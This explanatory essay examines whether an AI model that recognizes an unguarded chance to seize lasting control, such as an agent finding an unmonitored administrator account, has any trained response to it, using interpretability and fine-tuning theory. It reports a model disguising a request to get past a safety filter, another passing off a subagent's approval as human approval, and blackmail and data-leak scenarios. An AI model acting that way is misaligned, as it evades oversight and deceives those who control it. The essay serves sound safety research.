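# Recognizing a chance to seize power versus having a trained response to one

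## What is the difference between recognizing a chance to seize power and having a trained response to one?

An AI model has an opportunity to seize power when it could gain lasting control that its overseers have not granted and could not easily take back. The model needs the right concepts to recognize the opportunity, but what it then tends to do depends partly on how it was trained to behave. Developers try to train models to leave such opportunities alone, but they can't put a real one into the training data without running the risk they want to avoid. A model may therefore one day face an opportunity that it understands well but that its training on behaviour never included.

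Suppose that an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) maintains a company's servers. During a routine job it finds an old administrator account that works on every machine, and the log of that account's activity goes to a system that the agent maintains. It could use the account to take lasting control of the servers, and nobody would notice. If asked what it had found, the agent would accurately describe an unmonitored way to control the whole system, which nobody has authorized it to use. Administrator accounts, audit logs, break-ins and people who exceed their authority all appear many thousands of times in the text it learned from, but its training never rewarded or penalized it for what it did with an account like this one.

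### Where the concepts and the responses come from

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable weights. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, then moves it slightly in that direction. This change is called a gradient update. Post-training then applies the same kind of update using example conversations to imitate and rewards for answers and actions that the developer prefers.

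To predict the next line of a security manual, or of a thriller about a hacker, a network needs some internal pattern that stands for unauthorized access. Such a pattern is a representation, and a component of it that stands for one concept is a feature. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, build on the common hypothesis that features are directions in the space of the network's internal activity, so that a concept is present to the degree that the activity points its way. The readout is the part of the network that turns features into behaviour. In the simplest model it has one weight per feature, and the tendency towards some action is a sum:

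$$s = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, and $w_i$ is how strongly that feature pushes towards the action, or away from it if the weight is negative. Real networks are much messier and have no clean border between features and readout, but the sum is enough to show how a network can recognize a chance to seize power without having a trained response to it. In the server agent, the feature for "nobody monitors this account" may be highly active, even though its weight on the action "use the account" is only a by-product of training on other things.

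In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks recognizing a chance to seize power and having a trained response to one are at least related. Pretraining on human writing gives a model concepts like honesty and harmlessness very early, and he argues that this makes those concepts more likely to end up shaping its motivations. He grants that a system can know what the concepts mean without being motivated by them.

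### Two kinds of novelty

A situation is unfamiliar when the model's existing features do not capture it (novelty of representation). A response is untrained when no similar situation ever produced a gradient update on what to do there (novelty of training). The server agent is in a familiar situation but has an untrained response.

The usual technical term, "out of distribution", doesn't capture this difference, because it means only that an input is unlike the training data in some respect. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting such inputs, gives the example of a model that was trained to summarize news articles and then receives a cooking recipe. Any large language model has read a vast number of recipes in pretraining, so the recipe is new only relative to the later training on news. Anthropic uses the term in the same way on its Alignment Science Blog for a case much closer to the servers,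 in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers from context that it may be replaced, and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The model already has the concepts it needs for this test, but Anthropic counts the test as out of distribution relative to a training set of short conversations, because it involves long stretches of tool use and an opportunity that the model has to discover.

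Suresh and colleagues study a different kind of novelty, novelty of representation. They trained a small model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, because it is hard to say what would be new to a model trained on most of the internet. They then gave it stories with mistakes and counted its active features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal activity down into separate features. With a mistake in every word, nearly 30% more features were active than on clean text, many of them for concepts unrelated to the story. But nothing about the server agent's situation is garbled, so its feature count could be normal and its overseers would still not know what it was going to do.

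The clearest separation of the two senses comes from materials science. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the formation energy of crystals while withholding some of the data, such as every compound of one element. They call a test set "statistically" out of distribution if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training data, and "representationally" out of distribution if it lies outside the region that the training data occupy in the representation space. When they withheld magnesium, 76% of its compounds still fell in a region that other compounds covered well. When they withheld oxygen, 87% of its compounds fell outside, and predictions for those were nearly useless (an R² near 0, where 1 is perfect). Predictions for the few oxygen compounds inside the region had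 an R² above 0.9.

The server agent's situation lies well inside what it can represent, but this doesn't guarantee that its restraint will hold, even if representation decides the outcome for the crystal models. Those models learned both the representation and the prediction from the same data, so coverage of one came with coverage of the other. A language model gets most of its concepts from pretraining and most of its trained conduct from post-training, which uses far less material. It can therefore see many examples of server takeovers in pretraining and none in post-training.

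### The four combinations

Crossing the two kinds of novelty gives four cases, here with examples from the agent's work.

| | The model registers what is at stake | The model does not register it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training contained such situations | Familiar and trained: a user offers the agent administrator rights that it does not need. Post-training contained many such offers and rewarded turning them down. | Present but unnoticed: an exercise in repairing crashed software ran on a machine with a faulty permission, through which the agent could have taken the machine over. It repaired the software and never registered the permission. |
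| Training contained none | Familiar but untrained: the agent finds the unmonitored administrator account. | Unfamiliar and untrained: control of the company runs through a contract system that other AI agents devised after the model's pretraining. One setting would hand the agent lasting control, and it has no concept of what the setting does. |

The odd case is an opportunity that was present in training but went unnoticed. Such cases are probably not rare. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* points out that training environments are full of bugs and of strategies the engineers never considered. In the repair exercise, the gradient updates strengthened whatever led to a good repair. The feature for "I could take control here" was inactive, so its term in the sum was zero and the reward had no effect on it. The agent therefore learned no response to the opportunity as an opportunity.

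A developer could easily mistake this failure to notice for restraint, because the training logs might show that the agent could have taken over the machine five hundred times and never did. A later, more capable version might spot the same faulty permission at once. It would then recognize the chance to seize power but have no trained response to it, even though the training data hadn't changed.

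### Distance from the training data

The grid treats each kind of novelty as a yes-or-no matter, which is a simplification. Seth Herd (2026), in *Broadening the training set for alignment*, complains that the division into "in" and "out of" distribution is too broad, and that what counts is how far out a case lies and in what ways. He used to work in a lab that trained networks to recognize objects, and his example is a fork. Picture the training data as an island:

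- A network that trained on several forks, and now sees a similar new one from an angle it has met before, is near the island's edge. Herd puts most safety tests about here.
- If it trained on forks with three and five tines and now sees four, it is in a lake, with training data nearly all around it.
- If it trained on three to five tines and now sees two or six, it is in a bay: covered in material, shape and lighting, but beyond the data in the one dimension of tines.
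- A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a transparent table against the light, is far out to sea.

Herd places the hope that training as a chatbot will carry over to running the world somewhere near the wooden fork. (His remedy is to broaden the training data.)

Some evidence suggests that a new case's distance from the training data matters more than whether it falls outside the range of that data. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), once the learned space had enough dimensions, whether a new sample fell inside the region enclosed by the training samples was a poor predictor of error, and its distance from them was a better one. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar weakening with distance in language models. Extra training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI made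 a difference on tests close to those documents. In ordinary chat, the two versions behaved about equally well, and on agentic tests, neither differed from a model without the extra training.

The fork is a weaker analogy for the server agent, though, and Herd himself calls it loose. The wooden fork is hard because the network may not recognize it as a fork, whereas the server agent recognizes exactly what it has found. So the agent's distance from the training data has to be measured by something other than recognition, and nobody seems to know how to do that. One commenter on Herd's post had been asking researchers for a couple of years how to think about the shape of a language model's distribution, without getting a good answer. Another pointed out that a flat map is misleading for spaces with thousands of dimensions, where a short step in a random direction from the bay almost certainly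 ends deep at sea.

Maxime Riché, in *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, sorts the cases by what the model can still extract from its input. His claims are conjectures, and he cites a paper for only one of them, that a model which can extract nothing relevant will drift towards its baseline behaviour. That paper, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), found on eight datasets that as inputs grew stranger, outputs tended towards the single answer that would have done best in training if the network had ignored its input. The features shrank as they passed through the layers, until the network's constant terms dominated. The models were small and there were exceptions, such as adversarial inputs. Kang and colleagues also had some success with a safety measure based on this finding, which was to arrange the training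 so that the default answer is cautious. That could help with an unfamiliar opportunity, but not with the server agent, whose features are all active at full strength.

In Riché's next regime, the features still work but take more extreme values than any in training, and the model keeps behaving as it did at the edge of its training data. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), this happens because nothing beyond the data makes the network change its rule, so it extends the last rule indefinitely and answers as fluently as it does on familiar input. Riché also lists two other cases. In one, feature values that are each ordinary appear in new combinations, and the model may blend its closest trained behaviours. In the other, inputs are so distant or so adversarial that none of these patterns holds.

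The server agent best fits the regime where an input is new relative to fine-tuning (any further training after pretraining) but ordinary relative to pretraining. Riché conjectures that in this regime the model stops using the heuristics it learned in fine-tuning and goes back to those from pretraining. Something like this seems to happen with jailbreaks. According to *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), safety training often uses much smaller and less varied data than pretraining, and an unusual format can get a harmful request past it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that models may pick up behavioural tendencies in pretraining from what people have written about AI. The server agent might then do whatever AI systems do in such writing when they find an unguarded route to control, which would be bad if they mostly take it.

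Riché's conjecture is surely too strong as a general rule. Carlsmith observes that the good behaviour developers have trained into current models extends fairly well to inputs at least somewhat unlike the training data. So the open question is whether restraint that a model learned elsewhere extends to the familiar but untrained case. Carlsmith specifies that the question is whether the model will choose the options that fit its instructions, given that it can already tell which ones they are.

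A model's lack of training on a situation doesn't by itself settle how it will act there. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats the move to real opportunities as a leap that nobody can safely rehearse, but he also writes that he can be quite confident his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had the chance. That trust rests on long acquaintance and on a good idea of what Bob's decency responds to, and the second is much harder to know for a model. Herd gives the example of a network with a feature for honesty, which probably also has one for honesty when someone can tell. A reward for honest answers could attach mostly to the narrower feature. Similarly, if every reward for leaving control alone came where someone could tell, the server agent may have learned to leave control alone in general, or only when someone can tell. It would behave the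 same way in training in either case, but differently with the unmonitored account.

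## Do models already have the concepts that a real opportunity would call on?

The example of the server agent assumes that the agent understands what it has found. The agent has to recognize at least that lasting control of the servers is at stake, that nobody has authorized it to take that control, that an attempt would probably succeed, and that its overseers could not easily reverse the result. It would see the account as just a tool that came with the job if it didn't realize that it lacked authorization, and it would see using the account as a shortcut that an administrator could soon close if it didn't realize that the result would be hard to reverse.

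Pretraining very probably left the model with some representation of all four. But a concept can exist somewhere in the network without being active, or without making any difference, at the moment when the agent opens the account's log. Researchers who study the insides of networks test for a concept in three ways, which set different standards:

- A probe can read the concept. Researchers record the model's internal activity on texts with and without the concept, then train a small classifier, usually a linear one, to tell the two apart. If it also works on texts left out of its training, the activity carries the information.
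- The concept activates in new contexts. Researchers find a feature in one kind of material and check that it is active wherever else the concept is present, and inactive where it is absent.
- Changing the concept changes behaviour. Researchers strengthen, remove or swap the representation while the model runs, and check whether the output changes as the concept would predict.

### Why a readable concept may do nothing

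A probe has weights of its own, which the researchers fitted, and the model's readout doesn't use them. Write $h$ for the model's internal activity, $v$ for the probe's direction and $w$ for the direction that the readout uses for some action. Pushing the activity a distance $\alpha$ along the probe's direction changes the tendency towards the action to

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

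The effect of the push depends on how well $v$ lines up with $w$, and if $w \cdot v$ is zero, the push has no effect. The probe's accuracy depends on how well $v$ separates the cases, so it doesn't determine how much effect the push has.

The direction that best detects a concept inside a model often differs from the one that best steers the model's behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that a probe for how a model calibrates risk predicted that behaviour well (R² = 0.795), but the probe's direction was causally irrelevant to it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, for truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for detection and steering differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. One plausible reason is that a detector benefits from any component that cancels out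 noise, while pushing on those components has little effect.

The most instructive case comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in activation space for each word in the model's vocabulary. They measure how a small change to the activity $h$ at layer $\ell$ and text position $t$ alters the final layer's activity at that position and later ones, and average this over a thousand prompts:

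$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a layer's activity by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them.

The model read passages in Spanish and other languages without being told the language. The lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally often whether the task was to name the language, to name a famous author who wrote in it, or to continue the passage. Swapping the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. So the model used the readable concept to name an author but not to continue the passage. Similarly, a readable "nobody monitors this account" could affect what the server agent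 tells a supervisor who asks, without affecting which command it runs next.

A failed intervention doesn't settle whether a model uses a concept either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, as it moved through a grid. The researchers replaced its internal activity with activity from a version of the grid with the agent or goal in a different place. Replacing the activity in a single layer changed the next move in none of 456 runs, but replacing it in all layers always changed the move. Someone who had tried only single layers might have concluded that the model didn't use the positions.

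### Control, coups and concealment

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known features for power. The team trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and found features they labelled influence and manipulation, treacherous turns, biding time and hiding strength, and secrecy. The sample texts for treacherous turns are mostly everyday betrayals: a buyer who changes the terms once the deal is complete, a platform that adds advertising once it dominates, a prosecutor who breaks a promise after the confession. The feature seems to represent turning on people once you no longer need them, which is close to what happens in a coup but not obviously close to what happens when a model finds an unguarded account.

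Some of the features did carry over to quite different material. One for unsafe code was also active on pictures of people bypassing security measures, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Some passed the behavioural test too. With the secrecy feature held at five times its highest observed value, the model planned in its private notes to lie to the user, and a feature for backdoors made it write one. But five times the maximum is far outside normal operation. It shows that the feature can produce concealment, and leaves open whether it does so at ordinary strength. Templeton and colleagues themselves warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. They also examined which features mattered for one factual question, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect. (They call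 the example somewhat cherry-picked.)

More recent evidence comes from models acting as agents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes rare episodes in which early versions of the model broke rules and hid it. In one, a safety filter stopped the model from launching a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising the request. During these episodes, features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active, and Anthropic concluded that the model was aware that its actions were deceptive. This is good evidence that such features activate in real agentic work. It is weaker evidence about recognizing an opportunity, because the model was already acting, and an agent that has only noticed an unguarded account has nothing to conceal yet.

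Probes have a similar weakness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions "coup probes" from 2023, which learned to tell ordinary outputs from synthetic takeover attempts. These probes detect text that depicts a takeover, but a model can recognize that it could take over without producing any such text. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) reports that the deception in its tests was generally obvious to anyone who read the whole transcript.

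Anthropic's "defection probes" gave a more impressive result on models that had been trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger. The researchers derived the probe's direction from generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. The probe detected when the model was about to defect with an AUROC above 99%, which means that it ranked a random defection above a random harmless case more than 99% of the time. The researchers used no information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour, so the direction did activate in a new context. But the probe may have succeeded because these models had a strongly trained response to the trigger, which the server agent does not have.

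The closest example of a model recognizing an opportunity and not taking it is a blackmail scenario that Gurnee and colleagues examined with the Jacobian lens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair, "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice, and "leverage" and "threatening" just before the model's turn to write. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, partly because it also represented the scenario as staged. So at least one current model can represent the means of coercion in a situation as it reads about it, without going on to use them.

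The lens can only identify concepts that have a single-token name in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Some of its lists also make no sense to people reading them. Most of the published results are on Claude models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Blackmail also gives a model leverage over only one person, which is much less than lasting control of a system.

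### Permission, success and reversal

Evidence on the other three parts is thinner. Authorization is hard to capture because it depends on more than the operation. The same command on the same server may be allowed on Monday and forbidden on Tuesday because someone has revoked a right. *ResidualAuth* (2026) tests language agents on a long stream of events in which people gain, lose and delegate privileges, and the agent may act for someone only if that person currently has the right. To do well, a model must track a relation between a person, an operation and a time. A feature for break-ins won't track that relation, and it might stay inactive in the server agent's case, since the agent can use the account without breaking in. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns designers that the more general an interface is, the less safely anyone can infer authority from an operation's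 availability. The server agent could infer that it is authorized to use the account simply because the account is available.

People with security training mostly agree on who is allowed to do what in such cases. For *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of the filters that developers put around models, three annotators judged this independently, and all three agreed 93% of the time. So there is a fairly definite concept for a model to learn, but no one seems to have published a probe for it, let alone an intervention on it.

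The closest substitute is a probe for whether a request is safe. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) reports that probes trained only on models' internal activity while judging a request still worked better than chance on the same models' activity while choosing an action. This held in three models, with giveaway words removed and whole families of scenarios held out. Information about whether the request is safe is therefore still present when the model chooses an action, though it doesn't reliably determine what the model does.

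One audit by Gurnee and colleagues involves a concept closer to authorization. Claude Opus 4.6 got approval for its own action from an agent working under it, then presented this as approval from a human. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud" as the model wrote the message, and "unsafe" as it acted. The model apparently represented the approval as not genuine. This is a single case, chosen because it was striking, and nobody reports changing those representations to see whether the behaviour would change.

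Models carry some usable information about their own chances of success. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used linear probes to predict, before a model began its answer, whether the answer would be right. The signal may be harder to extract when the model reasons at length. With agents, a probe may seem to predict the outcome when it only detects that the task is hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tries to remove this confound by comparing runs of the same task. All of these probes concern assigned tasks. Whether a takeover would succeed also depends on how alert the overseers are and what they would do, and a model that predicts its own coding errors well could still be poor at predicting how overseers would behave.

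The evidence on irreversibility is limited to definitions. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which studies agents whose instructions change mid-task, distinguishes an agent's beliefs, which its operators can always roll back by truncating the context, from the changes it has made in the world. It defines an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation would take too many resources. Language models can apply such a definition when asked, but no study seems to have looked for an internal representation of irreversibility. That is unfortunate, because irreversibility is much of the difference between seizing power and breaking a rule.

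### Familiar parts in a new combination

Suppose now that the agent represents all four parts well. It could still fail to register the opportunity, because an opportunity is a particular arrangement of the parts. In the simple sum, a feature adds the same amount to a tendency whatever else is active. For the combination to have an effect of its own, an earlier layer has to compute a further feature that is active only when the parts occur together, roughly

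$$f_{\text{opportunity}} = f_{\text{control}} \times f_{\text{unauthorized}} \times f_{\text{feasible}} \times f_{\text{lasting}}$$

Even these four features together don't show that a model has recognized its own opportunity, because the same four would be active in an agent investigating a burglar's hidden account. There too, someone could gain lasting control without permission and would probably get away with it, but that someone is the burglar. To recognize its own opportunity, the model has to connect the features to itself and to the particular account, and a list of active features can't show whether it has. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens has this limit, since a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model binds the three together.

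Models can combine concepts internally, at least when the task calls for it. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 had "spider" active before it answered "8", and swapping in "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the middle step produced the matching answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But these questions combine well-known facts, and the models may have encountered many of the combinations before. The best example of a combination that was probably new is the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers of Opus 4.5, so the network was computing each step from the previous one.

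It is less clear whether the same thing happens when nothing calls for it. In another test, the model was asked which word came next in a passage, and it correctly supplied an adjective without the word "adjective" ever appearing in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked what part of speech came next in the same passage. Similarly, if a supervisor asked the server agent what it had found, the question itself might prompt the agent to put the parts together. The supervisor could then learn little from a good answer about what was active while the agent was just doing its job.

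The number of concepts a model can keep active at once may also matter. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any point, and one or two at a single layer. When the list was 80 words from one family, such as animals, nearly the whole family appeared after the model had read the first few words. But when the list switched from animals to colours, the animals largely disappeared after a single colour. An agent may learn about its permissions at the start of a job, about the logging system an hour later, and about the account at the end. If it already represents these as belonging to one theme, they might all become active together, as the animals did. If it doesn't, they may never be active at the same time.

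Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain summary of the same research, adds that deleting the most active contents of this workspace left the model fluent and able to recall facts, but multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. Combining separate pieces of information therefore seems to depend on a small part of the model's activity. Agents that do long jobs usually write out their reasoning, which lets them get around much of this capacity limit because they can write down one part and come back to it. The limit therefore probably causes some missed opportunities rather than a general inability to recognize them.

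Post-training also affects which combinations a model registers without a prompt. Gurnee and colleagues showed two versions of a model a message from a user whose pain had gone after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. While reading that the pain was gone, the post-trained version had "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" active. The version that had only been through pretraining had "pain", "now" and "feels" active, just as it did for a normal dose. Both versions gave similar answers. Training on conduct can therefore also change when a concept becomes active, so it isn't quite right to say that pretraining supplies the concepts and post-training supplies the conduct. A model with a lot of practice at declining excess permissions might register the unguarded account sooner, whatever it then did.

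A model can also misread a new combination because it looks too familiar. In the forum thread *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, one commenter proposes that a factory robot should stop whenever it can't compress what it sees into the representations it learned in training. Another replies that a new machine on the factory floor might have its own AI. The robot never trained alongside other AIs, but the machine may look enough like the old ones that the robot compresses it easily, but into a different representation than its designers would have wanted. The server agent could likewise compress what it finds to "leftover account, clean up later", since such accounts are common on old servers. It would then be confident in a representation that omits anything about control.

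### When the concept itself is missing

Opportunities that rest on something nobody has described, like the one in the AI-devised contract system, are a narrower category than they sound. If a model can read a manual that explains in ordinary terms that one setting transfers control of every company account, the new technology presents a familiar kind of opportunity. The model lacks the concept only if nothing in its context connects the setting to anything it already represents.

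The model's internal activity may still look busy in that case. Suresh and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts, like the misspelled stories, activated more spurious concepts in models. They used this to measure how far a prompt is from what a model handles well, and such a measure might flag a very unfamiliar contract system. It would help much less if the system's documents were written in ordinary prose about leases and invoices, because the model could represent the text well without having any concept of what the documents did.

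Researchers may also fail to find a concept that a model has because their tools are limited. Rare concepts appear as separate features only in larger autoencoders, and Templeton and colleagues say that their catalogue is incomplete. They also cite Othello-GPT, a network that plays the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for features meaning "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here", but the network represented the board as the current player's pieces and the other player's. A probe for "unauthorized" could fail in the same way if the model uses a different distinction that works just as well.

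If the concept is missing, the model probably can't exploit the opportunity on purpose. The forum thread quotes a similar argument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that a harmful failure has to use the model's intelligence, and that a part of the model that never did anything in training can't be intelligent. The thread's author objects that many of a network's components may still be handling familiar inputs in a strange situation. An agent might competently read and fill in the contract system's forms, change a setting to clear an error message, and so end up in control of the company without ever representing control as something it could take.

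## What does gradient training settle about cases it never contained?

Post-training never included an account like the one the server agent found, but it changed many of the weights the agent will use to decide what to do with that account. In a simple enough model, anyone can work out which weights changed and how the changes affect the decision.

Write $\varphi(x)$ for the list of feature activities in a situation $x$, and $w$ for the readout's list of weights. The earlier sum, here called the score, is then

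$$s(x) = w \cdot \varphi(x)$$

and the model takes the action if the score is positive. Suppose that each training example has a target score $y$, and that gradient descent reduces half the squared difference between score and target. One update then changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,\bigl(y - s(x)\bigr)\,\varphi(x)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The change is always a multiple of the example's own feature list. However long training lasts, the total change is therefore a sum of such multiples, which mathematicians describe as lying in the span of the training examples. If a feature was at zero in every example, its weight never moves, and the model leaves post-training with whatever value pretraining gave it. A feature that stayed at some other constant level is a different case. Its weight does move, but only together with the weights of the other features, so the data can't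 separate their contributions.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let the three features be "ordinary task", "rule violation" and "large gain of control". In post-training, the target score is +1 for an ordinary task, (1, 0, 0), and −1 for a minor rule violation during a task, (1, 1, 0). To meet the first target, the first weight must be 1. To meet the second as well, the second weight must be −2. Neither target affects the third weight. The unmonitored account is (1, 1, 1), so its score is −1 plus the third weight.

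| Situation | Features | Target | Score if the third weight is 2.5 | Score if the third weight is 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary task | (1, 0, 0) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Minor rule violation | (1, 1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unmonitored account | (1, 1, 1) | none | +1.5 (takes it) | −0.5 (leaves it) |

The two agents behave identically on everything in the training data, and one of them takes over the servers.

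Training could also include one example with a small gain of control, (1, 1, 0.2), such as a chance for the agent to extend its own session by an hour without asking. The target is again −1. Since 1 − 2 + 0.2 × $w_3$ has to equal −1, the third weight has to be 0. In this model, training on the mild case therefore also sets the score on the severe case, the account, to −1, whatever pretraining did.

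But the feature is only weakly active in the mild case, so the correction is slow. If the agent with the weight of 2.5 has already fitted the first two examples, it needs about 400 passes over all three, at a step size of 0.1, before its score on the account drops below zero. The correction also requires a target score. This agent's score on the mild case starts at −0.5, so the agent already declines. A trainer who corrected only wrong actions would therefore leave the third weight at 2.5.

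Infinitely many sets of weights fit the first two examples, one for every value of the third weight, and gradient descent ends at the set closest to where it started. Some training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and so would gradually shrink the third weight too. Another common addition, a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, would keep the third weight where it started.

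### How much an update on one case changes another

The third weight may be untouched, but the account's score also depends on the other two weights, which training did change. For small steps, there is a general formula for how an update on one input $x$ shifts the network's output $f$ on another input $x'$:

$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\; k(x', x)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}, \qquad k(x', x) = \nabla_\theta f(x') \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x)$$

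Here $L$ is the loss on the training example, and $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ lists how strongly each of the network's weights $\theta$ affects its output on $x$. The kernel similarity $k$ of the two inputs is large when the same weights push both outputs in the same direction, and zero when an update on one input does not change the output on the other.

In the linear readout, the kernel similarity of two situations is the dot product of their feature lists. The account has a similarity of 1 with the ordinary task and 2 with the minor violation. If the first two weights start at zero, training adds three times the ordinary task's feature list and subtracts twice the violation's, which gives (1, −2, 0). This changes the account's score by 3 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −1. If the third weight is 0.5, the score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so the agent would have taken the account before post-training but does not take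 it afterwards, although no training example contained a large gain of control. If the third weight is 2.5, the same training lowers the score only from 2.5 to 1.5, and the agent still takes the account.

Training therefore affected the decision even though it never changed the third weight. Whether a response is untrained is a matter of degree. In the example, training on ordinary tasks also worked against restraint, since it raised the score on the account by 3, while training on the violation lowered it by 4.

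*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a fuller version of the formula to study over-refusal, a case of restraint spreading too far in which a model turns down harmless requests. A language model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, so the similarity becomes a large matrix. The formula also applies directly only to the first token of a response, whereas the server agent could reach its decision over pages of reasoning and many commands.

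The formula measures how similar two cases are to the network, which may differ from how similar they look to a person. Training the network to refuse spare administrator rights will do little to make it leave the account alone if it handles the two cases with mostly different weights, even if a person would see the first as good practice for the second. A developer could in principle measure the similarity for a written version of the server case without training on it, because this takes only the two gradients. However, the real account might produce different gradients from the written version.

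Measuring these similarities is of little use if training keeps changing them. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) notes that the kernel can change during training as the network's notion of similarity evolves. In very wide networks with very small learning rates, the kernel stays almost constant. For language model fine-tuning, Ren and Sutherland report a weaker result, that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) relies on this finding. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows similar stability in a small handwritten-digit recognition task.

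If the kernel stays fixed, the effects of all the updates add up to a simple expression:

$$f(x') \approx f_0(x') + \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x', x_i)$$

The first term is the pretrained model's output, and the sum runs over the training examples, with a coefficient $\alpha_i$ for each. In this approximation, a case unlike every training example gets the pretrained model's response, and a case that resembles some of them gets a mixture. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) show in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning comes close to this when a penalty keeps the model near its pretrained weights. But their bound on the error grows with training length, and they acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always behave this way.

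Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) had earlier found similarly mixed results in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, which investigated why a model with a hundred million weights can learn from a couple of dozen examples without overfitting. In experiments on 14 language tasks, the kernel description often fitted when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, as in pretraining. Post-training for an agent is much longer and more varied than this fine-tuning, and a lot of it uses rewards for long sequences of actions. The expression is therefore probably a fair guide to how a single update affects other cases, but a poor guide to the result of a long training run.

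### When the features change as well

In a real network, training also changes the layers that compute the features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies the simplest model in which this happens, a network that computes features $Bx$ from an input $x$ and then applies a readout $v$. The paper compares training $v$ alone, with $B$ frozen, against fine-tuning both.

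If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds their targets, the gradient for the features is

$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to all the training inputs, then $Xu = 0$, so no update changes how the network represents $u$. This is the same fact as before, applied one layer further down. The new problem is that the readout changes at the same time, and it adapts to features that have changed for the training inputs but not for directions like $u$.

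A small invented case shows the effect. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, the pretrained feature is $0.7x_1 + 0.7x_2$, the readout weight starts at 0.2, and $x_2$ is zero in all the training inputs. Training only the readout raises its weight to 1.43, which makes the output correct for both $x_1$ and $x_2$. Fine-tuning everything raises the weight to only 0.89, because it also changes the feature to $1.12x_1 + 0.7x_2$. The output is then correct for $x_1$, but its coefficient on $x_2$ is 0.63 instead of 1.

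Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens in general in their model. At every moment of fine-tuning, the error on new inputs satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{new}}} \ge \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min\!\left(\delta,\ \delta^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert\right)}{\left(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert\right)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

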